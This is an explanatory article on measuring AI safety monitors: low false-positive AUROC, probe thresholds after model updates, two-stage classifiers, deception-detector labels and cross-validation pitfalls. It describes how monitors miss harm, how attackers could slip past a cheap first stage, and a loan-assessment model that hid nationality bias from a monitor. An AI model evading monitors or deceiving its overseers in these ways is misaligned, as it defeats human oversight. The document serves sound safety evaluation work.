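AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% cover one hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 0.99, even though it is useless at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations at 0.1%, and its recall then rises in a straight line to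 100%. Its AUROC is only about 0.975, so a team that chose by AUROC would pick the first monitor.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe work at Anthropic on cheaper monitors. They consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates, and recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy. As a compromise, they measure the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%. With this measure scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, the useless monitor scores 0.50 and the other 0.95.

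### A threshold fixed in advance

When researchers report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, they often use the threshold that flags 1% of the benign cases in the test set itself. A company has to set its threshold on older data and hope that new conversations get similar scores.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos tested whether a company can keep its probe when it replaces the underlying model. Each of the four base models in the study had two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on text from its stronger R1 model. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models with XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, and applied the probes unchanged to the successors.

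AUROC fell only slightly or not at all. On groups of XSTest prompts absent from training, the change ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a benchmark with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign according to its moderation labels, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos chose the layers using only training data, so selection on the test prompts cannot explain these results.

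The thresholds did much worse. The table shows the probes on their original base models.

| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Benign but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught, default threshold | Toxic prompts caught, XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 67% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 59% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 70% | 22% |
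| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 81% | 34% |

At the default threshold, where a probe gives a prompt a 50% chance of being unsafe, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. If 1% of a million conversations were of this kind, a probe that flagged 35% of those would raise 3,500 false alarms from them alone. The probes flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, but even flagging none of the 500 would be compatible with a rate of 6,000 false alarms per million.

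The XSTest threshold caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Tsatsos attributes this gap to the OR-Bench prompts' lower scores. Overfitting is probably a second cause. The probes had trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights gives its training prompts more extreme scores than new ones. If Tsatsos set the threshold on those scores, it would have been too high even for new XSTest-style prompts. The threshold was certainly high, because the default one caught 2.4 to 3.5 times as many toxic prompts.

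The distilled models provide cleaner evidence because the probes, default threshold and OR-Bench prompts stayed the same and only the model changed. The share of benign but alarming prompts flagged rose to between 38% and 68%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.042. A general rise in scores would have this effect, because adding the same amount to every score pushes more prompts over the threshold without changing their ranking, and so leaves AUROC unchanged. A company that keeps its probe after a model update should therefore set the threshold again.

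There are mathematical guarantees for thresholds, but they are limited. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold that flags a share $q$ of $m$ independent safe examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false-positive rate is at most

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million examples. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, so it is very conservative for rates near zero. The bound applies only if future safe conversations come from the same distribution as the examples, and it does not limit how many harmful ones the monitor misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends a single calibrated threshold as simple and effective, but notes that the quality of the score limits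 how well the monitor can perform.

### Catching what the model would have refused

Many chatbots refuse most harmful requests on their own. Suppose a model would refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and answer the other 10. A monitor that catches 95% of the requests the model would refuse and 50% of those it would answer has a recall of 90.5%, but it prevents only five harmful answers.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, split 647 harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered, and measured recall on each group. Seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes, all caught refused requests more often than answered ones. In one test, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.91 caught 67% of the refused requests but only 21% of the answered ones. Even with correct labels and no leakage, the usual recall would overstate how much a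 monitor helps, because it counts requests the model refuses anyway.

### When nobody knows the right label

People can read a request and judge whether it is harmful, even if they disagree about the label. Evaluating a deception monitor requires examples in which a model is known to be deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They attribute beliefs and goals to a model to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour.

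A false answer may be just a trained response. Researchers fine-tuned one model to answer wrongly whenever the user was called Alice. It probably learned to respond to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Another model, which other researchers trained to assess loan applications, is harder to interpret. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor did not detect the bias. The model could have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it could have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

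Role-play is another source of doubtful labels. One prompt in MASK, the lying benchmark that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their probes, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described its posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use. Larger and newer models mostly judged them much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though the researchers acknowledge that the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts are.

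A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, but after MASK prompts it almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who labelled Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie could therefore be mislabelling an honest answer.

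Suppose 80 of 100 test examples labelled "deceptive" are really role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A detector that recognises only role-play would have a recall of 80% but miss all the strategic deception. Adding more examples in the same mix would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't show how well the detector catches strategic deception.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find all of them useful but insufficient.

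Researchers could ignore the model's intentions and look for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, whether a prompt has changed that belief, and whether statements made during role-play count as falsehoods.

Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. However, any deception that a model does not mention in its reasoning is labelled "honest", so a detector that only recognises written plans to deceive would pass the test. Future models may also reason without writing their intentions down.

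Researchers can give a model a chosen false belief by fine-tuning it on invented documents, and could then treat that belief as known. The training sometimes fails, so they have to check whether the model holds the belief in the same ways they would check any other. This is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Studying agents as they carry out tasks offers better evidence in one respect, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But its actions also have more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

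Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic deception. They don't claim that the detectors will fail.

Their paper relies on arguments and a few case studies, so it does not show how many labels in existing datasets are wrong. Their arguments are strongest against claims that a classifier detects strategic deception. A classifier that detects instructed lying could still help engineers find out why a system gives false answers, as long as its score is reported as a measure of detecting instructed lying.

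### Probes on unfamiliar data

There is also substantial evidence in favour of monitors. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on synthetic examples to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets of other kinds, such as medical notes and tool use. The researchers also report that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the mean for any language model they prompted.

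The researchers guarded against several of the errors that inflate scores. They chose the layer, the probe design and the prompts for the competing language models without using the test sets. To reduce shortcuts, they removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. A word-based classifier trained on the remaining examples did much worse than the probe on the six datasets. Some shortcuts remained, however, and the probe rated a harmless message about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency" from "emergency exit".

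Two of the six datasets were not used in development, and the probes did well on only one of them. On a multilingual collection of attacks, the probes beat every competitor except the largest language model. On messages about mental health, they did worse than nearly all competitors, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why.

McKenzie and colleagues dropped cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, which makes their test sets easier than real traffic in one way. Errors in GPT-4o's labels could instead make the measured scores too low. Human annotators agreed with 86.7% of the labels. If 2% of the cases labelled low-stakes were really high-stakes, even a monitor that ranked every case correctly would catch only about half of the high-stakes cases at a measured false-positive rate of 1%, because the mislabelled cases would count as false alarms. The 43% recall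 of their best probe at that rate may therefore be too low.

The gain from 32 examples depends on finding them, and half of them were high-stakes. If the target were as rare as the 100 harmful conversations in a million, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 random conversations to find 16. Reading alerts from an existing monitor would be much quicker, but would yield only the kinds of harm it already catches. High-stakes conversations are presumably far more common than 100 in a million, so reviewers would have to read fewer conversations for the task that McKenzie and colleagues studied.

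McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a language model, and found that such combinations often did better than either part alone. In their experiment, the filter sent the language model the conversations with probe scores closest to the median. This works on test sets that are half high-stakes, because the median then falls between the two classes. In real traffic the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and they say they would not recommend this rule for deployment.

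### Anthropic's cheap first stage

Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar idea on requests for help with biological weapons. One of their monitors is a probe that averages its scores over recent tokens. For another, they retrained only the last layer of the chatbot's own model. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier that adds 2%.

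In a two-stage system, the cheap monitor reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the cheap one passes on. The cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the second stage and passes on 5% of conversations, the total is 5.1% of the cost of using the expensive monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues report savings of more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. (Their cost figures are illustrative, because the real ones are confidential.)

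The test data have some strengths. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised in ways absent from the training data, and about 2,500 came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards and obtained a harmful answer. A monitor's score on these 2,500 is therefore not raised by catching prompts the model would have refused. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, whose prompts resemble harmful ones, so the measured false-positive rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

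They separated choosing models from scoring them less strictly. They set the learning rate for partly retrained models using a rule that had come close to maximising test performance in early experiments. That could favour the retrained layer over its competitors, although one simple rule has little scope to fit the test set by chance. They also found that partly retrained models had a much higher validation loss than fully retrained models with the same test performance, so a team that chose by validation loss on synthetic data would have rejected some of the best options.

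Cunningham and colleagues state that they did not test attackers who adapt to these monitors. The attack writers were targeting other Claude models and did not know about the new detectors. An attacker who learns to get past the probe never reaches the stronger second stage, so a two-stage system could be easier to break than you would expect from its test score.

### What overstated scores do to decisions

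A company might release a model because it expects the monitor to catch 95 of the 100 harmful conversations in every million and miss five. If the monitor's real recall is 70%, it misses 30.

The team would notice the false alarms within days, because it would receive about 10,000 alerts instead of 1,100. Low recall is much harder to notice, because the 30 missed conversations are among roughly 990,000 that nobody reviews. Reading 1,000 of those at random gives only a 3% chance of finding one, so an inflated recall figure can go uncorrected for a long time.

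When there are too many alerts, reviewers also find fewer harmful conversations. At five minutes per alert, the team planned for 91 hours of review but now needs 839 to read every alert. If it keeps to 91 hours and reads a random 1,095 of the 10,069 alerts, it will find about eight harmful conversations. If it reads the 1,095 alerts with the highest scores instead, it would find about 41, under the same assumption of two equal bell curves.

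Inflated scores can also lead a company to choose the wrong monitor, because the inflation differs between candidates. A ready-made guard model may have trained on the benchmark, while a probe may lead because its developers tried hundreds of configurations and reported the best. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe probes that spend more computation on ambiguous prompts, and report accuracy up to 10% higher than with linear probes on particular categories of harm. They tuned the probes on a validation set, not the test prompts, but the figure is still the largest of many comparisons. The training, validation and test data also come from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, so the lead might not hold on data from other sources.

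Several monitors may cover for each other less than companies hope. Two monitors that each miss 30% of harmful requests would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent. In Karne's tests, 15 of 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a pair raised an alert whenever either monitor did, and the two shared a false-positive budget of 1%, no pair was better than the best single monitor.

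### When an imperfect monitor is worth having

Even the disappointing monitor in the example is far better than random selection. Its 10,069 alerts contain 70 harmful conversations, whereas 10,069 conversations picked at random would contain about one. Reviewers would read about 144 alerts for each harmful conversation they found, compared with about 12 if the monitor had performed at its reported rates. Either amount of reading is worthwhile to catch help with a serious attack, but probably not to catch mild rudeness.

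The monitor is harder to justify if its alerts block users, because it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 70 harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues likewise conclude that their probes and most of the language models they tested could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They think false-positive rates of 20% to 40% may be acceptable in a first filter.

A monitor with an inflated score can still do harm if the company relaxes other safeguards because of that score. Smith and colleagues think that a deception detector with any signal could reduce risk, but they want evidence that it works before anyone relies on it to take costly steps, such as pausing a deployment. Sending a conversation to a reviewer requires much less evidence. Deciding that a model is safe to release because the detector found nothing requires at least as much evidence as pausing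 a deployment, and a clean result on role-play is not enough.

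## How to test a classifier with few labelled examples

A team with a few hundred labelled examples needs them to train the classifier, choose among configurations and score the result. Using an example for two of these purposes at once can inflate the score. Nested cross-validation uses every example for all three, but in different rounds.

Suppose the team now has 300 labelled transcripts of chatbot conversations, ten from each of 30 sources, such as websites, customers and hired testers. Half the transcripts from each source are harmful. The team wants a probe that works on new sources, and it has 24 configurations to choose from (every combination of two instructions that follow the transcript, four layers and three penalty strengths).

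### Nested cross-validation with whole sources

1. Write down the 24 configurations, the measure of performance and the rule for setting the threshold.
2. Divide the 30 sources at random into five outer folds of six sources. All transcripts from a source, and all turns of a conversation, go into the same fold.
3. Set one outer fold (60 transcripts) aside. The other 24 sources (240 transcripts) are the development data for this round.
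4. Divide the development data into four inner folds of six sources.
5. Train each configuration on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, until each inner fold has been the held-out one. This takes 4 × 24 = 96 fits.
6. Pick the configuration with the best average inner score, train it on all 240 development transcripts, and set its threshold. This is one more fit.
7. Score that classifier once on the outer fold.
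8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for the other four outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $C$ configurations, Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as

$$K_o(K_i C+1) = 5\,(4\times 24+1) = 485$$

This takes little compute for probes. The team runs the language model on each transcript twice, once with each instruction, and stores the activations from all four layers. Training 485 linear probes on these activations takes minutes, whereas 485 fine-tuning runs of ten minutes each would take more than three days.

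The team keeps each source whole when splitting the data because it wants to know how well the monitor will work on new sources. If the monitor will only be used on the 30 known sources, keeping each conversation whole is enough. Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new in real use before choosing a split. They warn that repeating a split at the wrong level gives stable results that measure the wrong thing.

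### Where each choice belongs

| Choice | Where to make it |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Before the first split |
| Scaling, or picking the most useful activations | Afresh in every training part, inner and outer |
| Layer, penalty, way of combining tokens | Inner folds |
| Prompt wording from a fixed list | Inner folds |
| Prompt wording from an automatic optimizer | A new search in each outer round, on that round's 24 sources |
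| Random seed | Inner folds if the team keeps the best seed, otherwise fixed in advance |
| Threshold | After choosing the configuration and before scoring the outer fold |

Keeping the best of five seeds would increase the number of configurations from 24 to 120 and the number of fits from 485 to 2,405. Fixing the seed in advance requires no extra fits and, for logistic regression with a penalty, sacrifices almost no performance.

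This scheme does not work for prompts that people rewrite by hand. An engineer who reads the mistakes in one round and rewords the prompt will remember those transcripts in the next round, when some of them are test data. The team must either write every version of the prompt before reading any transcripts, or set aside some sources that the engineer never sees.

### What the average describes

The five rounds may pick different configurations, for example layer 14 three times and layer 20 twice, so the average score doesn't measure any single classifier. Raschka suggests thinking of model selection as another training procedure, and nested cross-validation measures how well that whole procedure works. To get a classifier to deploy, the team runs the selection once more on all 30 sources, which takes another 121 fits with five folds. The team has not tested this final probe, but it is probably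 slightly better than the average score suggests, because it trains on 30 sources instead of 24.

Ordinary cross-validation has the same limitation. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* (2024), Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues cite a proof of this for a simple Gaussian model.

Some researchers consider the extra work unnecessary. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) points out that the settings of the deployed classifier come from ordinary, "flat" cross-validation on all the data anyway. Nesting does not change which classifier the team deploys, so a team that only wants to pick one can skip it.

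A team that reports the best score from the same cross-validation it used to choose a configuration will tend to overstate accuracy. If the 24 configurations are all 80% accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the best score on 300 independent transcripts will be about 2 points too high. If mistakes also cluster within sources, it could be nearly 4 points too high. Barnard cites simulations in which nested cross-validation removed this inflation but made the scores more variable. The inflation in those simulations was worst at sample sizes in the low hundreds.

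(The name has a second meaning. *Cross-validation* (2021) uses "nested cross-validation" for an algorithm that estimates how far a cross-validated score is likely to be from the truth. It does not choose among configurations.)

### One sealed test set instead

The team could also run a single outer round. It would hold out six sources as a test set, choose a configuration by cross-validation on the other 24, and use the test set only once, to evaluate that configuration.

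| | Nested cross-validation | Sealed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | 485, plus 121 for the final probe | 97 |
| Transcripts scored | 300 | 60 |
| Standard error at 80% accuracy, independent transcripts | 2.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Standard error if mistakes within a source have a correlation of 0.2 | 3.9 points | 8.6 points |
| What the score describes | The selection procedure | The probe the team will deploy |
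| Likeliest misuse | Changing the list of configurations after seeing the outer scores, then running everything again | Opening the test set more than once |

With ten transcripts per source and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent transcripts. The standard errors for nested cross-validation are also somewhat too small, because the five probes share much of their training data.

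For 300 transcripts, nested cross-validation is usually a better choice than a sealed test set. When mistakes are clustered, the sealed set gives an interval of 17 points to either side, which is hardly narrow enough to tell a good monitor from a poor one. The sealed set becomes preferable as the data grow. With 3,000 transcripts from 300 sources, a sealed fifth would have a standard error of 2.7 points even with clustering, and the score would apply to the actual probe.

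A sealed set is also better when people write the prompts or when the builders have a strong interest in a high score, because someone outside the team can keep the labels. Baygin and colleagues see little benefit in nesting when the builders have no choices left to make about the classifier and have a large untouched test set.

The two methods can be combined. Cantrell and colleagues set aside half of their families for a final run and used nested cross-validation, with five outer and five inner folds, on the other half. While developing the procedure, they repeatedly adjusted the range of settings it would search. Nested cross-validation cannot correct for these adjustments, because they happened outside its loops, but a single run on the untouched half can show whether they inflated the scores.

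### Errors that no split repairs

Flaws that affect the whole dataset appear in every fold, so cross-validation does not reveal them. If all 30 sources are public collections of attacks, holding out six of them tests the monitor on other public collections, not on inputs from real users. If annotators labelled role-play as deception, a probe that detects role-play will score well in all five rounds. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 90%.

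Cross-validation does not remove contamination. If the language model was trained on the transcripts and their labels before the first split, every round tests the classifier on those same examples.

Grouping can also fail when too few sources contain harmful transcripts. If only four of the 30 did, at least one of the five outer folds would have no harmful transcripts, and the team could not compute recall or AUROC for that fold.

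### Leaving out one case at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation can bias a classifier's score, usually downwards, as Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) found in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. The method, which is appealing when there are very few examples, holds out a single case, trains on all the others and repeats this for every case.

In a dataset of ten harmful and ten benign transcripts, holding out a harmful one leaves 9 harmful transcripts among 19 (47.4%), while holding out a benign one leaves 10 among 19 (52.6%). With $N$ transcripts, the two shares always differ by $1/(N-1)$, so the class balance of the training data reveals the held-out label. Austin and colleagues built a dummy classifier that ignores the input and outputs the negative of the training data's average label, and it achieved a perfect AUROC of 1 on random data.

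Real classifiers tend to err in the other direction. A probe that finds no useful pattern predicts roughly the share of harmful cases in its training data. Holding out a harmful transcript lowers that share, so the probe scores held-out harmful transcripts lower than held-out benign ones. On random data, where a fair test would average 0.5, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions stay less close to the training share, averaged 0.48.

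A prompted classifier with five labelled examples could have the same problem. Suppose three of the five are harmful. When a benign one is held out, the prompt contains three harmful examples and one benign one, so a model that favours the more common label will lean towards the wrong answer.

Nested cross-validation separates choosing the penalty from scoring the classifier, but it doesn't remove the shift in class balance. In the inner loop, the shift favours weaker penalties, because a strong penalty pulls predictions towards the average. In the outer loop, it lowers the final score.

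Austin and colleagues correct the bias by removing one random training case of the opposite class each time, so that every training set has the same class balance. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, it raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021, so the bias seems to matter most when the classifier is weak. Using folds with exactly equal class balance also solves the problem. The team's folds of whole sources are balanced in this way because half the examples in each source are harmful.

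### Reusing a test set safely

Collecting new test data after every look at the old ones is expensive, so researchers have designed rules that limit what each look reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The builders can use the training data freely, but only a program has access to the holdout set. For each candidate, the program follows this rule:

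1. Compare the candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold plus some random noise, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

As long as candidates do not overfit, the builders learn from Thresholdout only that the training and holdout scores agree. Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random labels with 10,000 holdout examples. When they used an ordinary holdout set to check which input variables to keep, a classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on that set, though its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, this overfitting disappeared.

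The guarantee does not cover a holdout set of a few hundred examples. For 24 candidates, a budget of one, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.2 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used settings below what the proof needs, so the rule may work with fewer examples, but a 4-point threshold would still be too small for the noise in a small set. With 100 holdout transcripts and 80% accuracy, chance alone would move the holdout score more than 4 points from the true accuracy about a third of the time, and each such deviation could use up budget.

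Probes usually score 100% on their training data, so nearly every candidate exceeds the threshold. To avoid this, the team could use a cross-validated score instead, which the theorem allows.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler rule for the public leaderboards of machine learning contests. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so contestants learn nothing from small changes in score.

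With $n$ test examples, $t$ submissions and a step of $\eta$, the probability that the displayed error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n+(1/\eta+2)\ln(4t/\eta)+1\big)$$

For 300 examples and 24 submissions, even the best step guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 47 points of the true score, with 95% confidence. If the team had fixed the same 24 candidates in advance, a standard bound would put all their scores within 11 points of their true scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and five colleagues who query the same test set separately are in effect five accounts.

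These are worst-case guarantees, and the rule itself does better. A second version of the Ladder sets the step to one standard error of the difference in score between the new classifier and the best so far. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 20% of 300 transcripts, the step is 2.6 points. The best of 24 equally good candidates that differ this much would score about 3.6 points too high on average. The displayed score can be at most one step below the highest raw score, so at least 1 point of that average excess would remain. In Blum and Hardt's tests, which used 3,600 and 4,000 labels, the Ladder resisted a deliberate attack on the ranking and reproduced a real contest's ranking almost exactly.

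Rogers, Srebro and colleagues observe in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) that worst-case bounds for reusing test data adaptively are often no better than those from splitting the data and using a fresh part for each question. With a few hundred examples, it is more practical to reveal only whether each candidate classifier passes. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats repeated approval decisions as a multiple-testing problem and develops procedures for smaller samples.

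A crude version of this method shows how much the pass mark has to rise. Suppose a monitor must be more than 75% accurate, and the team accepts a 5% risk of approving one that is not. For a single test on 300 independent transcripts, the pass mark is about 79%. If the team can test five versions in turn, and each new version depends only on which earlier ones passed, there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible versions. Dividing the 5% among them raises the pass mark to about 82%. The three-point increase is tolerable, but the team can see only whether each version passed, not its score.

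### Setting the threshold on benign conversations

A false-positive rate depends only on benign transcripts, which are plentiful, though harmful ones are scarce. The team can therefore set its threshold on ordinary conversations not used to train or choose the probe.

If the monitor flags everything above the $r$-th highest score among $m$ benign conversations, a new benign conversation from the same population has a chance of $r/(m+1)$ of being flagged. With 9,999 conversations and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, the expected false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the true rate will lie between 0.05% and 0.17% in 95% of such batches. The 150 benign transcripts in the labelled set are too few to reach an expected rate of 0.1%, because even a threshold at their highest score has an expected rate of 1/151, or 0.7%.

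The batch does not need to be labelled if harmful conversations are rare. At a rate of 100 per million, a batch of 9,999 random conversations contains about one harmful one. If the rate were 1%, the batch would contain about 100, which could fill the top of the ranking and push the threshold far too high. Someone would then have to read the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold.

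In nested cross-validation, each outer round trains a different probe, and each probe's scores have their own scale. The team should therefore reuse the rule for setting the threshold ("the tenth-highest benign score") rather than its numerical value. They can then measure recall at the resulting thresholds on the outer folds and check the false-positive rate on a second benign batch. Barnard's software also reports a cutoff for a target true-negative rate by default.

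### Reporting what the team tried

To estimate selection bias, a reader needs to know how many configurations were tried and roughly how much they differ. A useful report would state, for example, that the team compared 24 configurations, had dropped 12 others earlier, and looked at the outer scores three times. Cantrell and colleagues list two ways of scaling, ten ways of selecting variables and 17 kinds of model, with up to 64 settings for each kind. Their total of up to 15,160 models per outcome seems to cover only the final search, not the trials that shaped it. They also attach a completed REFORMS reporting checklist.

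Leakage needs a different kind of disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model info sheet, in which researchers have to argue three points:

- The test set did not interact with the training data at any step of preprocessing, modelling or evaluation.
- Each input to the model is legitimate for the claim.
- The test set comes from the population that the claim is about.

None of the three asks how many configurations the team tried, so that number needs its own line.

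The main evidence for info sheets comes from the four civil war papers with leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that an info sheet would have made each error detectable. For example, researchers who have to explain how they filled in missing values must say whether they used the test data. But Kapoor and Narayanan designed the sheet themselves and reached this conclusion after finding the errors in the code. Their conclusion does not show that the original researchers would have completed the sheet correctly, or that reviewers would have noticed the problem.

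Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a model info sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer on the sheet may give reviewers false assurance. But they argue that a precise wrong claim is easier to challenge than no claim.

The count of configurations tried depends on engineers remembering them and reporting them honestly. An engineer who has tried different wordings for three months may sincerely remember only 20 of 60. Software can keep the count instead, if engineers can score a classifier on the labelled data only through a program that records every run. The log would still not record when an engineer opens the file and reads the transcripts.
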